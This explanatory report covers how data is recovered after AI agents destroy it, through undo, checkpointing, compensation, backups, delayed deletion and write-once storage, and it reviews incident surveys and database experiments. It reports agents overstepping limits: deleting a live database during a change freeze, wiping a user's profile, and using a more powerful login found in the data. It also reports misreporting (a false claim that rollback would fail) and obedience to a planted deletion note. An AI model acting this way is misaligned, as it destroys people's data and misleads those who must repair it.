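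The survey found 128 reports of someone using one of these mechanisms in a real run. The run recovered fully in 19, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome of the other 10 was unclear. Rollback recovered the run in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in 1 of 27.

A user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command to reverse a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. A user of Kilo Code, another agent, found that undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. After a Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for a stuck package installation, the agent ran a deletion command on the user's home folders.

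These counts don't measure how often undo fails. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is a GitHub issue, and people file issues when something breaks. Suppose users run an undo command 100,000 times and it works 99% of the time. If they report 14 of the 1,000 failures and one of the 99,000 successes, there will be one recovery in 15 public reports, the same as in the survey. Hapuarachchi also recorded only one outcome for each mechanism in each system, so a harness with hundreds of complaints about undo counts the same as one with a single complaint.

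The reports are better evidence of how recovery fails than of how often. Logs did best, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let users work out what had happened and repair it. (A log is also harder to fault, since nobody expects it to restore anything by itself.)

### When undo erases later work

Aider's user lost work because undo reversed more than the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

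- Someone or something recorded that state in full before the change.
- Whoever is undoing the change can already write the old state back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS failed the second condition, because only Railway's staff could bring its database back.

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort an agent's actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy.

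| Class | Recovery | Illustration | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed | Reading a file | Let the agent act |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Let it act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Making a booking that the user can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or set a budget beforehand |
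| R3, hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | None | Sending confidential data to outsiders | Never let the agent act alone |

The researchers then tested whether undoing an agent's mistake preserves the work other people do after it. In the file experiments, the agent edited a text file, someone else sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers undid the agent's change in three ways. Each result in the table held for all four versions of the file.

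| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Merge the two sets of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit |

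The same thing happened in a database when the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and undoing the agent's action deleted the table with the row in it. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed. In Git, a standard command for undoing the last commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's commit in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

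These tests were small, used files and databases created for the purpose, and made edits one at a time. They show that the loss can happen but don't measure how often it does.

GitHub has changed Copilot CLI's undo in the direction these results favour. In June 2026, GitHub warned that rewinding reverted the entire workspace, including the user's manual edits, and deleted every file created since the snapshot. The rewind could not be undone. By September, Copilot CLI restored only the files it had changed and skipped any that someone had edited since, although GitHub's page still included the old warning beside the new description. Someone has to fix the agent's mistake in a skipped file by hand, but that is much better than losing the newer work.

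Assigning the classes is harder than defining them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The reviewed ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools and were more cautious for 67 of the other 73. The draft also rated making a Git commit as restorable, which their tests showed was a mistake. If a merge was in progress, the documented undo brought the files back but lost Git's record of the merge.

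### Restoring the agent together with the files

An agent chooses each step based on its *context*, which contains the text of the task, the agent's earlier steps and their results. If undo restores the files but not the context, the agent still has a record of changes that no longer exist.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves and restores both:

1. Each time the model is about to choose a step, AgentRewind saves the context and the state of the project's files.
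2. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint from a list with short descriptions.
3. The agent writes a note on what it has learned, such as which approach failed.
4. AgentRewind restores the files and the context from that checkpoint, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They also removed one part of the system at a time.

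| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent carries on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding. The agent then works from an outdated description of the files. Claude Code's menu also offers this combination, as "Restore conversation", and anyone who chooses it should probably tell the agent what is now on the disk.

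Another experiment started from 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly. With AgentRewind, 30% of them recovered, compared with 8% when the agent tried again from the same point.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and list a set of image files, six of them deliberately malformed, without changing any. Under all three approaches, it ran the listing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When the agent carried on, it made new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. When it started again from the beginning, it got the originals back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed to complete the task in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the listing, kept its repairs and completed the task.

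These results come from favourable conditions, because the agent learned from the test after each attempt which requirement it had failed. An agent that deletes the wrong database may instead get a success message. The gain was also smaller on a second set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

Besides the agent's context, AgentRewind restores only the project's files. If the agent has made a payment since the checkpoint, rewinding does not reverse it, and the restored context has no record of it unless the note mentions it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents restored by current systems can repeat completed actions, including payments.

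### Compensation for effects outside the computer

Restoring a checkpoint can't reverse a payment, but a refund may be nearly as good. A refund is an example of *compensation*, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Database researchers developed the idea for *sagas*, long jobs made of smaller steps, each paired with a step that offsets it.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies compensation to AI agents. For example, an agent might book a flight and a hotel but then fail to book a car. RAC has logged the details of each booking. It retries the car booking if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool to make the booking. If that fails too, it works back through the log, cancels the hotel and then the flight, and reports the cancellations to the agent. To cancel the flight, RAC needs the name of the tool that reverses "book flight"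 and the location of the booking reference.

Developers can give RAC these pairs. Perera and colleagues also propose a field for them in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover tools and learn how to use them. MCP already has labels for tools that only read data or that may destroy it, but Waghmare and Sufi found that these labels can't express compensation. If nobody has supplied a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one.

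In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC managed this in two of three runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. Three runs are too few to say much about either model. RAC did better on easier tasks, with success rates of 97% to 100% in three kinds of customer service work.

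If RAC can't find an opposite for a tool, it treats the tool as having changed nothing. This is dangerous for actions such as sending an email, which has lasting effects but no opposite. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safer approach of sorting actions beforehand by whether compensation is possible, and requiring explicit authorisation where it isn't.

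Compensation can't replace backups when an agent deletes a database, because reversing the deletion requires a copy that the deletion didn't destroy. An agent can cancel a flight with only the booking reference, but it can't undo Railway's `volumeDelete` unless Railway or the customer still has the data.

None of the 38 harnesses and long-running systems in Hapuarachchi's survey offered compensation for an agent's outside actions. Two, Langflow and Letta, clean up after themselves when one of their own steps fails, which is a narrower function. Three of the 12 research prototypes had tested compensation, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using it in real work. (Hapuarachchi helped write RAC, which is one of the 12, and declares this.)

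The survey doesn't establish why harnesses leave it out. One likely reason is that coding agents do much of their work through shell commands. A travel company can pair "book" with "cancel", but nobody can list an opposite for every possible shell command. Harness makers instead rely on approval, *sandboxes* that limit what the agent can reach, and restoring local files. Research priorities may matter too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works and found more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve stored information than to how they recover from errors in it.

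### When the agent repairs its own mistake

After an accident, users often ask the agent what happened and whether it can repair the damage. The agent may base its answer on the same mistaken assumption that caused the accident.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. It then told him a rollback wouldn't work, but according to Fortune, he recovered the data himself.

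The agent may have invented its answer, or it may have lacked information about Replit's recovery options. Either way, the advice was wrong. The backup was fine, and Lemkin would have lost recoverable data if he had accepted what the agent told him. He told Fortune that, with what he had since learned about AI, "I would have challenged that and found out … it was wrong". Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

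In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 deleted a user's entire Windows profile after a request for a backup, according to a Tom's Hardware report based on the user's Reddit post. The agent was working through a Unix-style shell, which writes the path `C:\Users\` as `/c/Users/`. It expected the Windows form, mistook the other for a misplaced temporary backup, and deleted `/c/Users/harih/` to clean up, then apologized to the user for a "typo."

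The agent meant the deletion as a repair. One folder had two names, and the agent took them for two folders. It therefore concluded that something had gone wrong and that the "extra" folder was safe to delete. Claude Code stores its file copies in the deleted profile by default, so any that existed were probably lost too. The only source for this case is one anonymous post.

Wang and colleagues studied how such beliefs persist, using the full records of 95 failed agent runs. An AI model read each record and traced the error to its source. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty information or change.

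Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again. Most runs involved research questions rather than work on live data, and the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out agents that noticed an error and corrected it in time. The results still suggest that asking the same agent to try again is a weak safeguard, because the second attempt isn't independent of the first.

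Wang and colleagues judged that a separate checker could have caught many of these errors by reading the evidence that the agent had ignored, but they didn't test one. For a deletion, the checker could be simple. Listing the contents of `/c/Users/harih/` before deleting it would have shown the user's own files.

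## How often recovery fails after an AI agent causes damage

A company deciding how much to spend on backups would like to know how often an AI agent destroys data for good. The published numbers are hard to use because they describe three different rates:

- The *damage rate*, d, is the share of an agent's tasks in which it damages data.
- The *non-recovery rate*, u, is the share of those accidents after which the owner can't get all the data back.
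- The *shared-loss rate*, r, is the share of accidents that also destroy the owner's backups. This is the r in the earlier calculation of total loss.

An agent that carries out N tasks a year will cause about N × d × u permanent losses. The formula leaves out the shared-loss rate, r, because u already includes permanent losses that happen when backups are lost with the data. The two rates can differ a lot. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club count towards r but not u, because they lost their own backups along with the data but recovered from copies their providers held. If an agent permanently deletes a folder that never had a backup, only u goes up.

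### What the counts of accidents record

The largest collection of reports comes from Cyera, a data security vendor. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) searched 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system did harm without any attacker. The most common type of damage was deletion, with 65 cases that included dropped databases, wiped Git histories and dismantled cloud resources.

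Cyera's three main categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one category. Its chart also shows 69 deletions, while the text gives 65. Halamish and Tokarev call the damage "usually irreversible", but none of their categories shows whether the owner recovered, and PocketOS, their opening example, did recover.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, apply stricter rules. Each record needs a source they could open and a quotation that supports it, and they merged duplicate reports, which cut 602 candidates to 487 records. (They disclose that their employer also sells security products for agents.)

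| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 95% in the second row is not the chance that an agent's error does harm, because people rarely publish errors that did none, and most near misses never reach a registry. The row also combines failures of physical machines with those of software agents. The registry has a field for whether the harm was reversible, but too few sources include this information for Kumar and colleagues to analyse it. In 390 of the 487 records, the source also lacks information on whether any safeguard worked.

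A third collection, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), started with 16,586 issues that users had posted on the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. A vote among three language models narrowed these to 789 that appeared to describe a safety failure, and human reviewers confirmed 547. Of those 547, 134 involved a destructive operation and 170 led to data loss.

Data loss occurred in 31% of the confirmed failures. That figure describes the mix of serious complaints and doesn't measure how often a session ends in one. The severity scores come closer to measuring recovery. The reviewers gave 150 failures the top score, meant for immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 the next score down, for severe harm that someone could repair with a lot of work. But one example of a top score is an agent that wasted $2,400 on an oversized cloud database, so the 150 isn't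 a count of unrecovered data losses.

### Agents in front of a known hazard

Experiments can measure how often agents cause damage, because the researchers know how many times they ran each test. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline tests. Nearly every test had a control that kept the task but removed the hazard reported as the cause.

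In the scenario based on the Replit deletion, the agent had to fix a bug in a demonstration program during a ban on changes. The program's automatic tests used the production database, so an agent that ran them to check its fix wiped 1,206 records. The five models wiped the records in about half of these sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

Across all 108 tests, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the hazard was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. On 63 of the tests, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused the harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five. These figures cover every kind of harm in the reports, including leaked data and unwanted payments.

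They are rates for agents that have already met the hazard. The damage rate in ordinary work also depends on how often that happens:

d = P(hazard present) × P(damage | hazard present)

Suppose a dangerous setup like Replit's is present in one session in 1,000, and the agent causes damage in a quarter of those sessions. The damage rate is then 1 in 4,000 sessions. If the setup is present in one session in 20, the rate is 1 in 80. The experiment measures only how often the agent causes damage when the setup is present, and its hazards come from cases where an agent had already gone wrong. It also ends once the damage is done, with no attempt to restore anything.

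### Twenty-two scripted mistakes

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports an experiment that did test recovery. It compared what different database systems lose and what they can get back. The researchers develop LibreDB Studio, a free database tool. They registered their main design and predictions before running the experiment.

The experiment used an imaginary online shop with production and staging data, in which every fiftieth production record was marked as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if protected records were missing or altered in a way the task didn't call for, and the database's own recovery methods couldn't restore them.

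In the first part, which involved no AI, the researchers wrote scripts for 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting too many rows, changing every price, running a staging clean-up on production, and dropping a backup table kept beside the original. They ran each script on whichever of four common databases it applied to, once with no preparation and once with the minimum backup that the database's vendor describes, and then tried to recover the data.

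| Database | Mistakes that caused permanent loss with no preparation | Mistakes that caused permanent loss with the minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 15 of the 17 that applied | None |
| PostgreSQL | 17 of the 21 that applied | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of the 21 that applied | None |
| MySQL | 18 of the 21 that applied | None |

The minimum was a full copy plus an archive of the change log for PostgreSQL, a dump plus the change log for MySQL and MariaDB, and a copy of the database file for SQLite. The result was the same whether recovery started immediately or ten minutes later.

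Zero losses in every row is encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The researchers made each backup just after loading the data, and nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake. A real SQLite user who restored a copied file would lose everything added since the copy. The scripts also worked only inside the database, so none of them deleted a disk or closed a cloud account. Kaya and colleagues describe this part as a check that the vendors' recipes work from start to finish.

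In the recovery tests, one scripted mistake created a new administrator account. The PostgreSQL restore removed the account because it covered the whole server, including accounts. The MySQL and MariaDB restores covered only the shop's data, so the new account remained. Someone who restores either of these databases after an accident should therefore check the list of accounts separately.

### What agents destroyed on nine systems

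In the second part, AI agents did the damage. Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials on one laptop, using six small models that anyone can download and nine data systems. The main results come from four of the models. Each did 12 tasks on each system, repeating each task three times in each of three wordings, for a total of 432 trials per system.

Four tasks were ordinary requests, such as marking an order as shipped. The other eight contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. In one, the agent had to free space on a disk that was 95% full, and in another it had to clear old test data from staging. Nobody had set up a backup for these trials, so recovery depended on what each system keeps by default, plus a copy of the orders table stored in the production database.

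| System | Trials with permanent loss | Of these, trials that lost original rows | Trials that lost original rows when the agent had a restricted login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| Kafka | 49 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| MySQL | 66 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 14 | 13 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| SQLite | 67 | 27 | No user accounts to restrict |
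| Valkey | 57 | 48 | 0 |

Permanent loss ranged from 0 of 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. Agents were no less destructive on Cassandra, where they destroyed protected rows in 62 trials. But Cassandra by default takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, and those snapshots undid all 62 losses.

ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. Recovery undid 50 of the 67 ClickHouse losses that the researchers could test. Every loss on the other seven systems was permanent, because nothing in the default setup as tested could undo a completed deletion.

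The non-recovery rate was therefore 0% on one system, 25% on another and 100% on seven, even though the models and tasks were the same. The agent's actions affect d, but u depends mostly on what someone set up beforehand.

The favourable figures for Cassandra and ClickHouse may be too optimistic, because they come from replays in which recovery began within seconds of the damage. The researchers found after the original trials that the recovery step had done nothing, so they reset the two systems, replayed the agents' commands and tried recovery again. The replays matched the original damage in 193 of 194 cases. If staff take 12 hours on average to notice an accident, the earlier formula for waiting periods gives about a 1% chance of noticing within ClickHouse's eight-minute window.

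MySQL's figure may err in the other direction. MySQL keeps a change log by default, and if the log still holds the server's whole history, replaying it could rebuild the data. The researchers switched this log off while loading their data and cleared it before each trial, so replaying it couldn't restore what was lost.

### When the backup copy is what the agent deletes

In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the only protected rows the agent destroyed were in the backup copy of the orders table, and the originals survived. Of these trials, 154 came from a task in which the user listed the tables the application needs and asked the agent to remove everything else. The list left out the backup, so the agents were following the instruction literally. In the other 61, the agents dropped the backup to free disk space.

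Customers would not notice that kind of loss, because the shop keeps working. Staff discover the missing backup only after the next accident. If these trials are left out, agents destroyed original rows in 177 trials, or about 4.6%.

The trials on Valkey, which keeps its data in memory, come closest to measuring the shared-loss rate. Agents destroyed original rows in 48 trials and also destroyed the backup copy in 47 of them, though one of the 47 was probably a fault in the test equipment. Most of the losses came from two commands, one that empties a database and one that empties every database on the server. The second also immediately overwrote Valkey's default snapshot file with an empty one.

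A shared-loss rate of 47 in 48 can't be applied to other companies, because it depended heavily on how the data was laid out. The researchers had put production in the database where every connection starts. In 23 trials, an agent trying to empty staging forgot to switch databases and emptied production instead. If production had been elsewhere, the same mistake would have destroyed much less.

### The effect of least privilege

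Kaya and colleagues also tested *least privilege*, the usual advice on permissions, by repeating the trials with restricted logins. On most of the systems, these logins could change and delete rows but could not drop or empty whole tables.

Restricting the agents' login prevented the loss of original rows on Valkey and Kafka, where agents had mostly used commands that the restricted login blocked. It made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. In the disk-space task, when PostgreSQL or MySQL blocked an agent from emptying a table, the agent sometimes deleted rows from the same table instead, which the login allowed. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

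The scripted mistakes show the same gap. On the three databases with user accounts, the restricted login blocked all 12 attempts to drop a table, but only 3 of 12 mass deletions and none of 6 mass updates. The permission an application needs to edit orders also lets it ruin them.

The restricted login did protect the backup copy. On PostgreSQL, trials with any permanent loss fell from 59 to 22, almost entirely because agents could no longer drop the spare orders table. In rare cases, an agent found a more powerful login in the data and used it.

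Some of the remaining damage wasn't accidental. In one task, a customer support note told AI assistants to delete all cancelled orders. Agents that followed it caused 11 of the 21 losses of original rows in PostgreSQL and 10 of the 31 in MySQL. Those trials tested whether agents would obey planted text, so a count of accidents should exclude them.

### How far the experiment carries

The models were far weaker than those most companies use. They completed only 8% to 26% of the ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, and Kaya and colleagues call them "mistake generators" for comparing databases. A more capable agent might make fewer mistakes, or it might get further with a harmful plan. In a smaller set of trials, the largest model was better at the ordinary tasks but caused permanent loss about as often as the two smaller ones (12.7%, against 10.8% and 12.0%). That comparison is weak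 evidence because each task ran only once per wording.

The 432 trials per system also provide less evidence than 432 independent trials would. Repeats of the same task gave the same outcome at least 94% of the time, so the evidence is closer to a dozen separate tasks. The differences between the restricted and unrestricted logins were large on Valkey and Kafka, but no single system's difference in lost original rows passed the strictest statistical test. The researchers added the count of original rows after seeing their first results, and no person independently validated the program that scored the trials.

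An agent's own report would not have reliably shown what needed restoring. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of it, usually because it ran out of turns before writing one. Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the data itself with its earlier state.

### Reports of permanent loss

Reports from real users give a different view of u, because nobody chose their backups for an experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The paper excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

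Someone had suffered harm in 158 of the reports, and another 49 demonstrated an attack that would cause harm. The researchers graded recovery for these 207 reports, except those with too little information.

| Outcome | Share of reports with a known outcome |
|---|---|
| Total loss | 23% |
| Partial loss | 17% |
| Recovery with substantial effort | 29% |
| Easy recovery, for instance with one Git command | 31% |

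The first two rows show that 40% were unrecoverable. This is the only direct estimate of u from real use among these studies, but it covers more than accidental deletion. It includes demonstrated attacks, and 17% of the harmful operations across the reports were leaks of passwords and keys. Zhong and colleagues point out that nobody can undo a leak.

We also can't infer r from the 40%. The examples of permanent loss are personal files that had no backup and work not yet saved in Git. In those cases, there was no copy that could share a failure domain with the data. If such cases are typical, many of these users would gain more from making a first backup than from isolating an existing one. The study didn't classify losses by why recovery failed, so we can't tell from it whether such cases are typical. The survey of agent harnesses didn't separate these reasons either.

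### What ransomware surveys measure

Figures on r exist for human attackers, though they come from vendors. For *The Impact of Compromised Backups on Ransomware Outcomes* (2024), the security company Sophos surveyed 2,974 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. 94% said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded. Together, these figures imply that attackers compromised the backups of about 54% of the organisations. The success rate ranged from 30% in technology and telecoms to 79% in energy and utilities. Sophos sells protection against ransomware, so it has an interest in a high number, and the respondents judged for themselves what counted as a compromise.

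The ransomware figure of r = 0.54 may be too high to use in the earlier calculation for an AI agent. Ransomware attackers look for backups on purpose, because a victim who can restore the data has less reason to pay. They may spend days inside a network finding the backup server and stealing its password. An agent that deletes the wrong folder usually has no reason to look for the backups, so its r could be well below 0.54 in a company that keeps them under a separate login.

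At other companies, r could be much higher. If the provider deletes the backups along with the database, as happened at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, r for that deletion is close to 1, regardless of the industry average in a ransomware survey.

A compromised backup also doesn't always mean a total loss, since the organisation may have another copy. Every respondent in that calculation had already suffered an attack, so the survey doesn't measure how often damage occurs in the first place.

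### Who reports an accident, and who doesn't

Like the reports about undo, these reports probably overstate failure, because someone who restores a deleted folder in two minutes rarely writes about it. The size of the error can be calculated. If people are k times as likely to report a permanent loss as a recovered one, the true non-recovery rate u follows from the share f among the reports:

u / (1 − u) = (1/k) × f / (1 − f)

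With f at 40%, the answer depends heavily on k.

| Value of k | True non-recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 30 | 2% |

None of these studies estimates k. For individual developers, k is probably above 1, because they have little to lose by complaining. For companies, it could be below 1, because a firm that has permanently lost its customers' data has strong reasons to keep quiet, while one that recovered the data may publicize how it did so.

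People also can't report damage they haven't noticed. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. Accidents that stay hidden until the backups expire are among the most likely to be permanent, but they are also the least likely to appear in such a sample.

Studies that rely on one post per case will also miss some late recoveries and so overestimate u. A user who posts an hour after the accident often doesn't know yet whether the data can be recovered. A reader who saw only Crane's first post about PocketOS would have recorded a loss with no confirmed way of recovering the newest data, but the provider restored it the next day.

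Many incident records also contain errors. Wang and colleagues checked 253 of them against the best sources they could find and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Another two conflicted with their sources, including the record about the Swedish television season that an AI agent had supposedly deleted.

The choice of sources can change a result considerably. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24% of the records in which a generative AI agent had acted. Leaving out one prolific security researcher's website raised the figure to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raised it to 40%.

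The counts are reported without the total number of tasks that agents carried out, so we can't tell from them whether the risk per task has risen. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump starting that December, which they attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. Wang and colleagues list 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. If people gave agents six times as much work in 2026, the count could have risen that much with no change in the risk per task.

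Agent makers could supply the denominator, since they know roughly how many sessions their users run. Cloud providers know how many customers ask them to restore deleted data and how many of those requests fail. These studies had no such records, so they can't estimate how many permanent losses a company should expect from its agents in a year.

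## Delayed deletion and write-once storage

In the experiment on nine data systems, only Cassandra and ClickHouse could undo the agents' deletions, because both keep deleted tables for a while by default. Many storage services offer similar time-based protections. A *soft delete* hides data at once but removes it only after a waiting period. *Write-once storage* holds a copy that nobody can change or delete before a set date. Both protections work without identifying which requests are mistakes, so they don't depend on predicting what an AI agent will do.

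### From request to removal

In March 2025, Railway began waiting 48 hours before deleting whole projects. Customers had often asked it to restore projects they had deleted by accident, and staff could do so only some of the time, according to Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025). Railway extended the same delay to volumes that August, according to *Changelog #0252* (2025).

Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains what happens when someone deletes a volume in the dashboard:

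1. **Request.** Railway checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second login code if the user has set one up.
2. **Hidden state.** Railway writes a deletion date, 48 hours ahead, into the volume's record and emails the administrators. The data stays on the disk.
3. **Waiting period.** A background process waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to end.
4. **Undo.** If someone cancels, Railway clears the date and restores the volume.
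5. **Final removal.** Otherwise Railway detaches the volume and tells the machine that holds it to destroy the storage. The command is recursive, so it also destroys any snapshots under the volume.

If the process hits an error, it clears the deletion date, which is the safe way to fail. But in the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, a request deletes the volume immediately unless it includes a flag for delayed deletion. It would be safer to delay every deletion unless the request explicitly specifies otherwise.

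A pending deletion can confuse people when the interface doesn't show it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway customer meirelon reported deleting a volume and still seeing it in Railway's list. The deletion had worked and the volume was in its waiting period, but meirelon concluded that the command had failed and tried four more ways of deleting it. An AI agent that checks its own work could make the same mistake and move on to a more destructive command. As meirelon suggested, a message such as "queued for deletion" would have prevented the confusion.

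The way to undo a deletion can also be hard to find. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (July 2026), an anonymous Railway customer described trying to rescue a deleted development database by attaching its volume to a running service. Railway had frozen the volume, and the way to restore it was through a link emailed to the administrators. The customer learned this too late and lost the data.

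### Every route has to wait

A waiting period protects data only if it applies to every way of deleting that data. If an actor can choose among several routes with different waiting periods, the data is protected only for the shortest of them, and if any route deletes immediately, the waiting periods on the others give no protection.

Railway's API let the agent at PocketOS delete data without a delay in April 2026. Railway closed this gap within days and announced the change on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026). Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes" through the API now wait 48 hours, but that claim seems too broad.

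| What someone deletes at Railway | Route | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| A volume | Dashboard | 48 hours since August 2025 |
| A volume | API | 48 hours since late April 2026, none before |
| A project | Dashboard | 48 hours since March 2025, with an option to force the deletion |
| A project | Command-line tool | 48 hours since April 2026, though Railway's statements conflict |
| An environment | Any | None, according to Railway's staff |
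| Tables inside a database | A database command | None |

An environment is a complete copy of an application within a project, such as production or staging. In *Can you restore a deleted environment?*, inpacchi asked to recover one, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were "immediate and permanent". Another customer, ebuka101, lost a production environment with thousands of users. In *Accidental Deletions of live Environment*, ebuka101 cited Abdelwahab's article on the 48-hour delay, and Railway answered that the article didn't cover environments. The data was already gone. Deleting the environment had therefore bypassed the delay on the volumes inside it.

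Railway's statements about deleting projects conflict. Its *Changelog #0284* (2026) announced on 3 April that the command-line tool's `delete` command would now wait 48 hours. On 18 June a customer used the tool to clear out empty duplicate projects and accidentally deleted a live one, along with the data of the shops that used it. In the thread *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026), Railway replied that deletions through the tool or the API were immediate and that only deletions through the dashboard were delayed. There were no backups, and the thread closed with no report of whether Railway's storage team had found the data.

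That reply may only have repeated the old rule. But Railway's source code for version 5.7.0 of the tool calls the API to *schedule* a deletion, which suggests that immediate deletion is a separate operation that older programs might still use. Railway's *Manage Projects with the Public API* also warns that deleting a project "cannot be undone". A customer who depends on the delay should create a test project, delete it by each route and try to restore it.

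A service may also let users skip the wait. Roboflow, which hosts tools for training image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects for 30 days, but users can empty the trash immediately, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. If an agent has permission to do that, the 30-day delay doesn't protect against it. Railway's 48-hour delay for volumes is firmer. When alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, asked staff to remove a volume early, Railway sent an automated reply: "This window cannot be shortened".

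The wait varies a lot between providers. The storage company NetApp keeps deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default, so a volume deleted as the office closes can be permanently gone before staff return the next morning.

### Versioning and locks in Amazon's S3

S3 is AWS's *object store*, a service that keeps files (called objects) in containers called buckets. Many companies store database dumps there.

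With *versioning* on, S3 keeps the old version of an object when someone overwrites it. When someone deletes the object, S3 hides it with a *delete marker* but keeps its data, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*. This works like a soft delete with no time limit. But a caller with permission can permanently delete a version by giving its ID. Owners can also set lifecycle rules that remove old versions automatically, as AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains. Versioning therefore protects against a program's ordinary deletions, but not against a program that lists the versions and deletes each one.

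Object Lock closes that gap by giving each version a date before which S3 won't delete it. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the program that uploads the object can set this date, or the bucket can have a default duration, which S3 adds to the time of the upload. With a default of 60 days, a dump uploaded on 1 March stays locked until 30 April, unless the program sets its own date.

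Who can remove the lock early depends on its type.

| Type of lock | Who can extend it | Who can shorten or remove it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Anyone with permission to set retention | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | Anyone with permission to set retention | Nobody, not even the account's root user |
| Legal hold | It has no end date | Anyone with permission to set legal holds |

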